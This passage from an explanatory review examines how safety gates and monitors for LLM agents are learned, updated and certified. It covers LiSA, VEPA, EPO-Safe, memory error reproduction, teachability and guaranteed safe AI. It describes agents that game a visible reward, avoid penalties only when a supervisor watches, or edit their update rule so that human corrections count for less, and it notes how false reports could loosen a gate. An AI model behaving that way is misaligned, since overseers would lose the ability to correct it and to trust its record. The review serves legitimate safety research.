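Adding up the updates shows that the left-hand side equals $|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|/(\gamma T)$, so the proof only requires showing that the level can't move far. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every answer, no error is possible, and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, an error is certain, and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.

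With $\gamma = 0.01$ and an initial level of 0.1, the bound is $0.91/10 = 0.091$ after 1,000 nights and 0.0091 after 10,000. If the target is also 0.1, the average error is at most 19.1% over 1,000 nights and at most 10.91% over 10,000.

This theorem does not assume that the future resembles the past, but it bounds only a long-run average and does not guarantee that any single episode is safe. The 1,000 nights could include 191 errors, and each could be a deletion that destroys files. The gate also loosens after a run of correct nights. After 100 in a row, the level has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, even if the next night is just as dangerous. The update also needs the true answer every night, including nights when the gate blocked the deletion, so somebody has to check for backups afterwards each time.

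### Learning policies from reported mistakes

LiSA revises gates in which an LLM decides whether to allow or refuse an action. It changes the advice in the LLM's prompt and keeps the LLM fixed. Users report the gate's mistakes during the day, and at the end of the day a larger model turns the new reports into at most three broad policies in plain English. One such policy is that people in confidential jobs may still share public information. When similar reports have opposite correct answers, LiSA also writes narrower local rules for telling them apart.

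A broad policy enters the prompt only when it has enough support. LiSA counts the evidence for the policy, $s$, and against it, $c$, and models the policy's unknown accuracy with a Beta$(1+s,\,1+c)$ distribution. The policy qualifies if this distribution gives at least a 95% probability that its accuracy is 0.55 or more. With no evidence against the policy, the 95% lower limit on its accuracy is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$. This is 0.549 for four supporting reports and 0.607 for five, so the policy qualifies at the fifth report. If one report contradicts the policy, it needs about seven in support.

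The requirement is weaker than it looks. When LiSA writes a new policy, it counts every mistake reported that day as support if the correct answer matches the policy's, even if the mistake concerned a different situation. Five wrong refusals on unrelated subjects could therefore be enough to admit a more permissive policy. Local rules don't have to pass the test, and LiSA can create one from two similar reports with opposite answers.

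Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two privacy benchmarks and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. They simulated 5 to 10 days with 50 or 60 requests a day, reported only the gate's mistakes to each method, and scored each method on separate cases. They compared LiSA with a fixed LLM and three methods that use memory. AGrail keeps a safety checklist, Synapse looks up similar past cases, and ReasoningBank, in the version they tested, writes broad policies but has no local rules or evidence test. The scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on the allow and refuse decisions. A perfect score is 1.

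| Share of reports that were wrong | LiSA | ReasoningBank | Synapse | AGrail | Fixed LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.891 | 0.857 | 0.818 |
| 10% | 0.933 | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.818 |
| 20% | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.818 |

Broad policies help a lot when the reports are correct, but a wrong report can turn into a policy that affects many later decisions. The evidence test limits this damage. Removing the test lowered LiSA's score from 0.917 to 0.854 when a fifth of the reports were wrong, but made almost no difference when all the reports were correct.

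The improvement has been measured but not proved. A theorem bounds the expected error of each broad policy that passes the test, but with the default settings the bound is $0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5$, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem also doesn't cover how the LLM applies the policy, and Kim and colleagues claim no guarantee for the whole system. The gate must make at least five mistakes before LiSA can use its first broad policy. Some may be wrong refusals, which only delay work, but others may allow harmful actions.

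### Symbolic rules that a verifier has to accept

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses executable rules instead of policies written in English. An LLM converts each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the sensitivity of the data, the recipient and whether anyone authorised it. A rule might block any action that sends confidential data to someone outside the organisation. The gate starts with no rules, and an LLM can decide any case that no rule covers.

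VEPA revises the rules after each round:

1. An LLM proposes up to 30 changes, guided by the gate's past mistakes.
2. A verifier rejects any version that contains an invalid rule, or two rules that could give opposite answers for the same action. The fields have finite lists of values, so code can check this exactly.
3. VEPA scores each remaining version on how well it repairs past mistakes and how well it preserves past correct decisions. It keeps the version whose lower score is highest.
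4. A rule in that version takes effect only when past cases support it strongly enough.

For the last step, VEPA also uses a Beta distribution, here for the rule's error rate, and requires the median to be at most 5%. With no contradicting cases, a rule needs 13 supporting cases to pass. One contradiction raises this to about 32, and two raise it to about 51. This standard is lenient, because a rule can pass with up to a 50% chance that its true error rate is above 5%. Requiring 95% confidence instead would take 58 supporting cases with no contradictions.

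Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on a mixture of three agent safety benchmarks, revealing the correct answers for half the cases after each round. They compared it with methods including Hoeffding Tree and RIPPER, two older rule-learning methods that don't use an LLM to write rules.

| Method | Final F1 | Previously correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |
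| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |

The F1 scores cover only actions for which VEPA had an active rule, which could favour VEPA. On the separate benchmarks, its rules came to cover 80% to 89% of new actions. A combined system, in which an LLM decided on actions the rules did not cover, also did better than the alternatives. In another test, F1 fell by 0.13 without the verifier and by 0.03 without the evidence requirement.

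An F1 of 0.86 means that roughly one decision in seven was wrong, since the benchmarks contain about as many safe cases as unsafe ones. Yet every active rule had an estimated error rate of at most 5%. Part of this gap probably arises because VEPA counts the cases that suggested a rule as evidence for it, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge can make the error estimates too low. Testing each rule only on later cases would avoid this, but rules would take longer to become active.

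VEPA proves that its active rules are valid, never contradict one another, and always give the same answer for the same record. It does not prove that a rule is right or that the LLM filled in the record correctly, so its accuracy gains, like LiSA's, are measured rather than proved. A rule that refuses something takes effect only after at least 13 cases in which refusal was the correct answer. If the agent had already carried out the actions in those cases, it would have taken at least 13 harmful actions by then. In the experiments, the cases came from recorded transcripts, so nobody was harmed.

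The fixed fields create two further risks. If the LLM can't determine a value, it enters "unknown", and an unknown recipient counts as "not external". A rule that allows sending data to anyone who is not external would therefore also allow sending it to unknown recipients, unless the rule explicitly excludes them. The fields also limit what VEPA can learn. If the record has no field for court orders, VEPA can't learn a rule about them, however many reports it receives. It can learn new combinations of known risk factors, but someone has to extend the record when a new kind of factor appears.

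### Learning from warnings without explanations

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) examines how much an agent can learn from very little feedback. An LLM agent plans its moves in a small simulated world, where it receives a visible reward. A hidden score measures what the designers actually want. When the agent does something dangerous, it gets a warning that identifies the step but not what was wrong with it. After every three episodes, the LLM reviews what happened and rewrites a short list of safety rules, which goes into its prompt for the next three.

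In one world, a box blocks the agent's direct path, and pushing the box straight down leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. After three episodes with two warnings, the LLM wrote that approaching the box from the north is dangerous but approaching it from the west is safe. It then took the longer route and got no more warnings. This rule is more precise than "be careful with boxes", and a person can read and correct it.

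Gallego tested the method, EPO-Safe, in five such worlds. The paper reports one run round by round, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the worlds, two or three of the first three episodes led to warnings, and no later episodes did. The fifth world had no warnings at all. Gallego ran each test three times, and the median number of warnings in the last three episodes was zero in every world. But in one of the three runs, the agent still pushed the box into the corner in all of the last three episodes.

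These results come from measurements in very simple worlds, without a proof. In most worlds, the agent also needs two or three dangerous episodes to learn to avoid the danger. These episodes are harmless in a simulator, but in a real system the first one could be a trap.

A lack of warnings also does not prove safety. One world has a penalty tile and a supervisor who is present half the time. The safe route has a hidden score of 41, and the route across the tile scores 17. With Claude, the median number of warnings at the end was zero, but the median hidden score was only 25, the average of one safe route and two trips across the tile. The warning goes off only when the visible reward leaves out the penalty, so an agent that crosses the tile in front of the supervisor gets no warning.

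False alarms did limited damage on average. When half of all harmless steps produced a warning, the hidden score fell by an average of 15% across the five worlds, but the drop ranged from nothing in some worlds to 59% in the one with the supervisor. Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to do more damage, because an agent can notice that a false alarm doesn't fit the pattern, while a missed danger looks like a success.

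Unlike the other methods, EPO-Safe changes the planner. Its rules are advice, which the LLM may ignore. An engineer could encode the same rules in a gate, but would first have to check that they are correct.

### When experience makes an agent worse

An agent may struggle to discard a wrong lesson. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a process called error reproduction, in which an agent stores a wrong rule, follows it in a later task and stores a record of that task. When the agent draws new rules from its records, the same error can reappear.

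The storage agent, for example, might note that sites with new hardware always have backups. It then plans deletions at those sites, and its records of those nights make deletion look normal there. A later summary turns this into a separate rule. If an engineer finds and deletes the first note, the records and the later rule remain.

Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments in simulation, using three LLMs. The success rates below are averages over the nine combinations of task type and LLM.

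| What the agent keeps between tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Rules and records of past tasks | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance written when useful and then discarded | 59.9% |

Most kinds of memory helped on average, so the paper's title is too pessimistic. But storing rules was usually worse than storing only records, and it could be worse than having no memory. On the science tasks, the agent with Llama-4-Scout succeeded 9.4% of the time with no memory and 7.2% with both rules and records. A more direct test used the last method in the table but let the agent keep its guidance for later tasks. On the household tasks, the success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama-4-Scout and from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

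These tests show that storing rules can do harm, but there is weaker evidence that error reproduction causes it. Wang and colleagues found that earlier bad rules were associated with later ones, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. An LLM judge attributed 52% of the failures to the agent following something in its memory. In 20% the remembered lesson was wrong, and in most of the others the agent applied a correct lesson to the wrong case or misused it.

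Chance also explains some failures of this kind. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed on 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. Existing memory methods had similar or higher rates. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the record it came from, so the agent can check the lesson before acting on it. This lowered the rate to 4.5%, compared with 6.5% for the same lessons without the links.

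On the two benchmarks where Lee and colleagues tested lessons from failed and successful runs separately, agents scored higher with the lessons from failures. But without links to the records, lessons from failures alone also caused the most new failures, over 9% on both benchmarks. When a run fails, the agent has to guess which of its many actions went wrong. Anyone who wants to turn an incident into a safety rule faces the same difficulty.

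Both studies measured task success, which is different from safety. An agent that buys the wrong item because of a bad lesson fails at its task but may harm nobody, while one that learns to skip a slow safety check may succeed more often. A fixed gate still enforces its rules when the planner has learned a bad lesson, but a gate that is revised from experience can learn a bad lesson too and stop enforcing them.

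There is less evidence about harm to safety. According to Lee and colleagues, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) found that agents behaved less safely when they reused experience from harmless tasks. Gallego gives an example from a simulated boat race in which the designers want the agent to go clockwise. An agent with a fixed prompt did so and had a hidden score of 20. Another agent, which rewrote its own rules after seeing only its visible reward, learned to go the wrong way, so its median hidden score ended at −10.

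Gallego interprets this as reward hacking, in which an agent pursues its visible reward at the expense of the intended goal. But the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent seems to have just learned a bad strategy. The software had also falsely reported to the agent after every episode that there were no safety warnings. In another world, learning from reward alone made the agent much safer, because the dangerous action also reduced its visible reward. These experiments show that learning can make a safe agent unsafe, but not how often this happens.

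### Updates that tighten and updates that loosen

If a gate changes often, people can't review every update before it takes effect. The designer then has to decide which updates can go ahead without review, and it matters whether an update tightens or loosens the gate.

An update tightens a gate if the new version blocks at least everything the old one blocked. Any sequence of actions that gets through the new gate would also have got through the old one, so if the old gate never let a bad prefix through, the new one doesn't either. This holds even if the update came from an LLM's mistake or an attacker, as long as the gate doesn't substitute actions of its own and blocking is safe.

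Loosening a gate allows actions that the old guarantee didn't cover, so it requires new evidence that those actions are safe. The gate's own history provides little of it, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. Counting approved cases is also slow when a mistake would be serious. To be 95% confident that a rule wrongly allows at most one action in 1,000, VEPA's model would need about 3,000 supporting cases and no contradictions. VEPA's default is 13 cases, whether the rule allows actions or refuses them. For the storage agent, having someone check the backup system would be quicker and more reliable.

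Both LiSA and VEPA let the designer require stronger evidence for allowing than for refusing, which seems sensible. However, both teams used equal thresholds in their main experiments, and Kim and colleagues say they have not shown that separate thresholds control the balance between wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing.

It isn't always obvious which updates loosen a gate. Deleting or narrowing a refusal rule can loosen it, and VEPA also switches a rule off automatically when too much evidence contradicts it. A refusal rule with 13 supporting cases and no contradictions is active, but after one contradiction it needs about 32 supporting cases to stay active, so a single false report could switch it off. The LLM would then decide the cases that the rule would have refused, and it might allow them. VEPA's rules use a finite vocabulary, so software could catch many such changes by checking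 whether a new version allows anything that the old one refused. No such check exists for LiSA's plain-English policies.

A gate that only tightens can end up blocking too much. Gibbs and Candès's update only tightens if the target error rate is zero. Starting from a level of 0.1 with a step size of 0.01, the gate can make at most 11 errors, however long it runs. But after the eleventh it never allows another deletion, because its level can't rise again. Even if each update blocks only 1% of the safe plans that still get through, about 37% of the plans that originally got through remain after 100 updates. An attacker could speed this up by reporting dangers that don't exist. Where blocking is itself dangerous, as with the overloaded power grid, even a tightening update needs review.

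For most gates, it therefore seems reasonable to apply tightening updates at once and review them later, but to hold loosening updates until someone approves them. When the court order arrives, the storage gate can start blocking deletion of files about the dispute that night. If it blocks too much, the extra files take up some disk space until somebody corrects the gate. When the case ends, a lawyer should confirm that the order has expired before the gate lets the agent delete the files about the dispute again.

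## Whether safety assurance requires learning

When the court order reaches the storage company, an engineer learns about a new danger and changes the gate. The planner learns nothing, yet the agent is safer than it was the day before. Someone who says that safety assurance requires learning could mean any of three claims:

- The planner must learn across episodes while it is in use.
- Someone must revise the safeguards in the light of experience.
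- The system must stay correctable, so that revisions still work when people make them.

Some of these claims can be true of a system while others are false. If engineers keep revising the gate around a frozen planner, the safeguards improve and the system stays correctable, although the planner never learns. A planner that rewrites its own memory every night without anyone checking the results does learn, but the safeguards stay the same and the agent may become harder to correct.

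The definition of agentic AI in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) doesn't settle whether a planner has to learn in deployment. The paper defines agentic AI as a system that, among other things, adapts its internal state after reflecting on outcomes, and the last stage of its agent loop is "Learn". But an agent that adapts within a task and then resets would also fit the definition, and the "Learn" stage includes offline updates, which people can control.

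### The argument that the planner must learn

The claim about the planner needs an argument like this one:

1. Assurance has to cover conditions that nobody foresaw.
2. A fixed mechanism can handle only the conditions that its designers foresaw.
3. Only learning across episodes can handle the rest.

An agent that runs for years will almost certainly encounter unforeseen conditions. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) lists several ways an agent can get worse without anyone changing it: the provider may update the model, a search index may go stale, a tool may change its interface, or a permission may expire.

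However, to "cover" new conditions could mean that the agent does its job well in them, or only that it does no serious harm. Safety assurance needs the latter, and a gate can sometimes prevent serious harm without identifying what has changed.

### A gate that blocks whatever it doesn't recognise

Suppose the storage gate has a list of permitted commands, each with its own conditions, and blocks everything else. When the software update adds the "compact" command, the gate blocks it because it isn't on the list. This works even though the designers had never heard of the command, because they only had to know that archiving is safe and that deletion is safe when there is a trusted backup record.

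A fixed mechanism can therefore handle some conditions that its designers did not foresee, as long as they foresaw enough safe actions and made blocking the default. However, it will also block some safe actions. If the compact command is harmless on sites with backups, the gate will still block it until someone adds it to the list. This is a minor problem for an agent with a narrow job and a few tools, but such a gate would block most of the work of a coding agent with a shell, where almost every command line is new.

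But this gate can only block what looks unfamiliar. It would still miss the change that makes the backup service leave a record even when a backup fails, because deletion is on the list and the record looks normal.

Every rule depends on reading some input, so no rule can prevent all misreadings. Designers can make them less likely by checking the same fact in another way. For example, the gate could restore ten randomly chosen files from the backup before each deletion and compare them with the originals. All ten checks would pass about 0.1% of the time if half the files were missing from the backup, but about 90% of the time if 1% were missing. A learning planner that reads the same record is no better at avoiding misreadings, because it gets no sign of the change until a site has lost files.

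An agent that controls a hospital pump is a harder case still, because there may be no safe way to stop the pump. If the pump delivers a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, interrupting the drug can be dangerous within minutes, so blocking is no longer harmless and the induction proof doesn't apply. When the patient's readings show a pattern the gate doesn't recognise, the gate could keep the pump at the last approved rate and sound an alarm. But that rate may be wrong for the patient's new condition, and the alarm helps only if a nurse arrives in time.

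Neither a fixed gate nor learning across episodes can guarantee safety in every unforeseen condition here. What the planner learns from this patient comes too late to help them, though it might help the next patient with the same pattern. This patient needs a controller that responds to their blood pressure from minute to minute, and a planner that resets after each patient can do that. The pump example therefore shows that blocking by default has limits, but not that the planner has to remember earlier patients.

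### When people do the learning

The argument's last step is that only learning across episodes can handle what remains. This is plausible if "learning" includes an engineer reading incident reports and rewriting the gate, but then it follows only that someone must revise the safeguards. The conclusion that the planner itself must learn would follow only if people couldn't make those revisions.

People can often find and fix a flaw in an agent without the agent having to learn from experience. Qi and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft patched it.

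The main weakness of revision by people is the time it takes. Suppose 1,000 sites run the storage agent and, after the backup service changes, one in 500 nightly backups fails but still leaves a record. On average, two sites lose files every night. The total damage depends on how the problem is corrected.

| How the correction happens | Sites that lose files first |
|---|---|
| Someone blocks all deletions after the first night | About 2 |
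| A program revises the shared gate after 5 reports | About 6 |
| A program revises the shared gate after 13 reports | About 14 |
| People take two weeks to notice and correct the gate | About 28 |
| Each site's planner learns only from its own losses | Eventually about 1,000 |

The figures of 5 and 13 reports are the minimums that LiSA and VEPA require before a new policy or rule takes effect. A program can thus be faster than a slow team, but a person who blocks first and investigates later can be faster than either program. The last row is by far the worst, because every site has to suffer its own loss before its planner changes. Sharing lessons across sites matters much more here than whether a person or a program draws them.

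The table assumes that every loss is discovered the next morning. In practice, a customer may not notice that a backup failed until they need a file months later. An automatic method can't learn from a loss until someone reports it, so its speed gives no protection in the meantime.

Automatic learning has a clear advantage for some tasks. Attackers can change the wording of fraudulent emails every hour, faster than most teams can review rules. Each mistake a fraud filter makes is usually small, and users report many of them quickly. With the pump, people can't block everything while they investigate, so patients remain exposed for as long as a revision takes. Even in these cases, it may be enough for the gate, the fraud filter or the pump's alarm to learn while the planner stays fixed.

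### Noticing that something has changed

People can revise a safeguard only if they find out that it has stopped working. Levy and Berger describe an agent in the legal department of a major aerospace company, built by staff who were experts in their own field but not in software reliability. When someone asked how anyone would detect a failure and who would be alerted, nobody could answer.

They propose continuous assurance, a recurring process that collects evidence about whether an agent is still fit for use and sends any problem to a responsible person. The organisation first lists everything the agent depends on, such as its model, tools, data sources and permissions. It then writes a "readiness contract", which sets out the minimum conditions for using the agent. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, these might be:

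- The agent can reach its source documents.
- Test queries return current and relevant material.
- Each tool runs and returns the expected fields.
- The output has the required structure.
- The agent has a named owner, and there is a known person to contact if something goes wrong.

Checks run on a schedule and after any known change, such as a new version of the model. If an important agent fails a check, the organisation may restrict its use until someone fixes the problem.

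For the storage agent, the contract could include a test restore from the backups. If all 1,000 sites ran this test on the same night each week, two of the tests would fail on average, so someone would probably discover the faulty backup service within a week. Neither the planner nor the gate has to learn anything for this to work.

There is little evidence so far on how well continuous assurance works. Levy and Berger built a prototype LLM-based auditor and tested it on six scenarios they had written, with the right answers fixed beforehand. It got all six right, but they didn't measure how many real faults it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. They also point out that the auditor needs checks of its own, because the model and tools it depends on can change.

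### The argument that the planner must not learn

Some people would draw the opposite conclusion, that a system with a safety case should not learn at all:

1. Safety evidence is about an identified system.
2. Learning changes the system.
3. So every update voids the evidence.

Learning across episodes makes safety harder to assure when the evidence comes from testing. If an agent completes 3,000 independent test episodes without a violation, and the tests resemble real use, one can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below 0.1%. That confidence applies only to the agent as tested, because its violation rate could be higher after it rewrites its memory. An agent that learned every night would need 3,000 new test episodes a day to justify the same confidence.

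An update voids only the safety evidence that relied on what it changed. The induction proof covers every planner behind the gate, including one that learns, so the proof still holds after an update to the planner. Updates that only tighten the gate also preserve its guarantee, and a verifier can check some other updates before they take effect.

That reliance can be hard to see when a gate uses a fallible judge. Suppose that, in tests on emails from a frozen planner, a classifier wrongly passes 1% of those that contain personal data. A planner that learns which wordings get through will use them more often. The error rate will then rise even though the classifier has not changed, because the rate depends partly on how the planner writes its emails.

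The safety evidence can also become invalid while the planner is frozen, because the identified system includes the tools, data and permissions around the planner. Levy and Berger's examples show how these can change while the agent's own settings stay the same. The argument is a good reason to keep changes few and visible and to check each one, whether or not it comes from learning, but it doesn't justify banning learning when the safety evidence covers every version that could result.

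### Staying correctable

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) defend a version of the claim that a system must stay correctable. They focus on self-modifying agents, which can alter their future learning by changing what they can represent, how they update on evidence, and which changes to themselves they accept.

They call such an agent teachable if, after any series of changes that its controls permit, it can still take in new information from people, such as corrections, revised constraints or different goals, and use that information in its beliefs and decisions. They argue that a safe self-modifying agent must behave acceptably now and remain teachable.

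Wang and colleagues distinguish teachability from having an online learning loop, so this should not be read as a claim that safe agents must keep learning. In one of their examples, an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its own update rule so that corrections count for less. If each edit halved their weight, a correction would have less than a thousandth of its original effect after ten edits. The agent would still be learning throughout, and it might be getting better at its tasks.

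An agent can also lose teachability for statistical reasons. The more complex its possible behavior, the more examples it takes to steer it. If the agent's edits add complexity while people can supply only a limited number of corrections, the agent may treat each correction as a special case. For instance, the storage agent might stop deleting files about the one dispute that someone complained about but keep deleting files about the next.

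Wang and colleagues also grant that constraining and testing an agent's behavior is a valid strategy for fixed systems. A frozen planner can't remove its own ability to accept corrections, because it doesn't modify itself. People correct it from outside by changing the gate, the prompt or the model. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim that a fixed planner must start learning. A fixed system can still become uncorrectable, for example if the only person who knew how to change it leaves the company.

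Their experiment is small, and they describe it as an illustration. They trained a simple classifier on synthetic data, once with a cap on total updating and once without. They then gave both versions the same limited correction and measured how much each improved on separate correction data.

| Measure | With cap | Without cap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the correction | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 | 0.058 |
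| Gain from the correction | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |

The versions looked equally good before the correction, but the uncapped one gained about 12% less from it. This is the direction Wang and colleagues predicted. However, the difference of 0.0006 is smaller than the reported spread around each gain, which is more than 0.003. The uncapped version also only trained for longer and did not rewrite its own update rule, so the experiment doesn't test self-modification directly.

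One proposal is that a self-modifying agent should accept a change to itself only if the change preserves both its usefulness and its teachability. To test teachability, someone could apply a fixed set of corrections and measure how much the agent's behavior changes. This check is in effect an admission gate that screens changes to the agent instead of actions in the world. It has to sit outside the agent's reach, or the agent could loosen it, so this proposal for a safe learner depends on a part that the learner can't change.

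### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Researchers in the guaranteed safe AI programme, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, rely mainly on checks of this kind. In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its environment, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model. Each output must pass this check before it can affect anything.

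The main objection is that the proof applies only to the model, which may be wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software had no internal faults, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and about 20% of the risk comes from software, according to one analysis. Eliminating the software risk would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

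Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the programme only replaces one problem with another, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He supports formal verification as one method among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

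*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the programme's co-authors, accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, which is easier than being exact. A model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. A sound model for the storage agent might treat a backup as possibly missing, regardless of its record, unless a restore test has just succeeded. This model would stay correct if the backup service changed how it writes records. But it would permit fewer deletions, and someone would still have to show that the restore test is reliable, as Hatfield-Dodds would point out.

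The reply also suggests handling surprises with a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicted, and switches the system to a more cautious controller if the two disagree. This fixed rule catches some unforeseen conditions because it doesn't require identifying what went wrong. It can't catch a failure that produces no unusual observations until it is too late, such as a bad backup that nobody has tried to restore.

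A related design, the black-box simplex architecture, fits the hospital pump better than simple blocking. An advanced controller sets the drug rate, and a simpler, well-tested one stands by. At each step, the system checks whether the simple controller could still return the patient to a safe state from any condition the next few steps might produce. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over immediately. The check only needs to cover a short period ahead, and it works whether or not the advanced controller learns. But it relies on a model of how patients respond to the drug, and that model has to be sound even for a patient unlike any previous one.

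Dickson argues that guarantees will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. The reply is that short guarantees can still be useful, because engineers could approve a system for a limited time and shut it down, or switch it to a safe mode, if they can't verify it again before that time runs out. Dantas and colleagues agree with Dickson about the time horizon for current LLM agents. They find run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but report that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

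How far the programme can go depends heavily on how narrow the specification is. Dickson argues that nobody could prove a piece of DNA harmless without simulating the human body, and notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A reader commented on the essay that the proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make listed pathogens. That guarantee is much more feasible, but it wouldn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. A synthesiser that made only sequences from an approved list would avoid this gap, but it would block most new research.

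Learning still has a place in this programme, mostly before deployment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes research on turning what an AI system has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check. It notes that this works better for some kinds of knowledge than others. For example, a physicist could write down how to steer a rocket, but not how they recognise their own mother. It also says that sound models of the physical world remain hard to construct. When monitoring shows that such a model is wrong, someone has to revise it, so the programme also needs learning after deployment, even if the AI being checked never learns.

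### What certification rules require

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and high-risk AI must decide whether a product may learn after approval. Their answers differ, and most of the rules were written for products other than LLM agents.

Aviation is the strictest field. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published guidance on machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2). The guidance assumes that the developer trains a model, freezes it and then seeks approval for the frozen version. If the model learned in flight, the evidence used to approve it would no longer apply to it.

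The formal rules are still in preparation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA's first proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

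SAE International and EUROCAE are also preparing an industry standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which their committee was aiming, as of August 2025, to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate report on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), with a target of June 2027. Reinforcement learning is a training method, and a developer could freeze the model afterward, so the separate report doesn't show that the committee plans to allow learning in flight.

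Under guidance the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. The changes can be manual or automatic, so a device could in principle learn while in use, within the limits of its plan.

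This approach answers much of the objection that every update voids the evidence, because the FDA reviews the procedure for making updates together with the device. Suppose the maker of the pump plans to retrain its software for detecting low blood pressure every three months, and to release a new version only if it passes a fixed set of tests. The FDA would assess that procedure at the start. But the procedure covers only changes the maker foresaw. If an unexpected danger requires a different kind of change, the maker may need new approval, so this form of learning helps least in the unforeseen conditions that motivated the argument for learning.

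The EU's AI Act also allows some products to learn after they go on sale. For high-risk systems that do so, Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, much as an agent's stored mistakes can lead to new ones. Under Article 43, changes that the provider specified at the original assessment don't require a new assessment.

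The post-market monitoring rules in Article 72 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems whether or not they learn. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have similar duties to investigate or report failures in service.

| Rules | May the product learn in use? | Who must learn from failures? |
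|---|---|---|
| EU aviation guidance | No, the developer freezes it before approval | The manufacturer |
| FDA change control plans | Yes, within an authorised plan | The manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, with controls on feedback loops | The provider |

None of these rules requires the product itself to learn, but in all three areas the company behind it has to keep learning from how it performs. The agent in the aerospace legal department didn't learn from its failures, and nobody else had the job of doing so.
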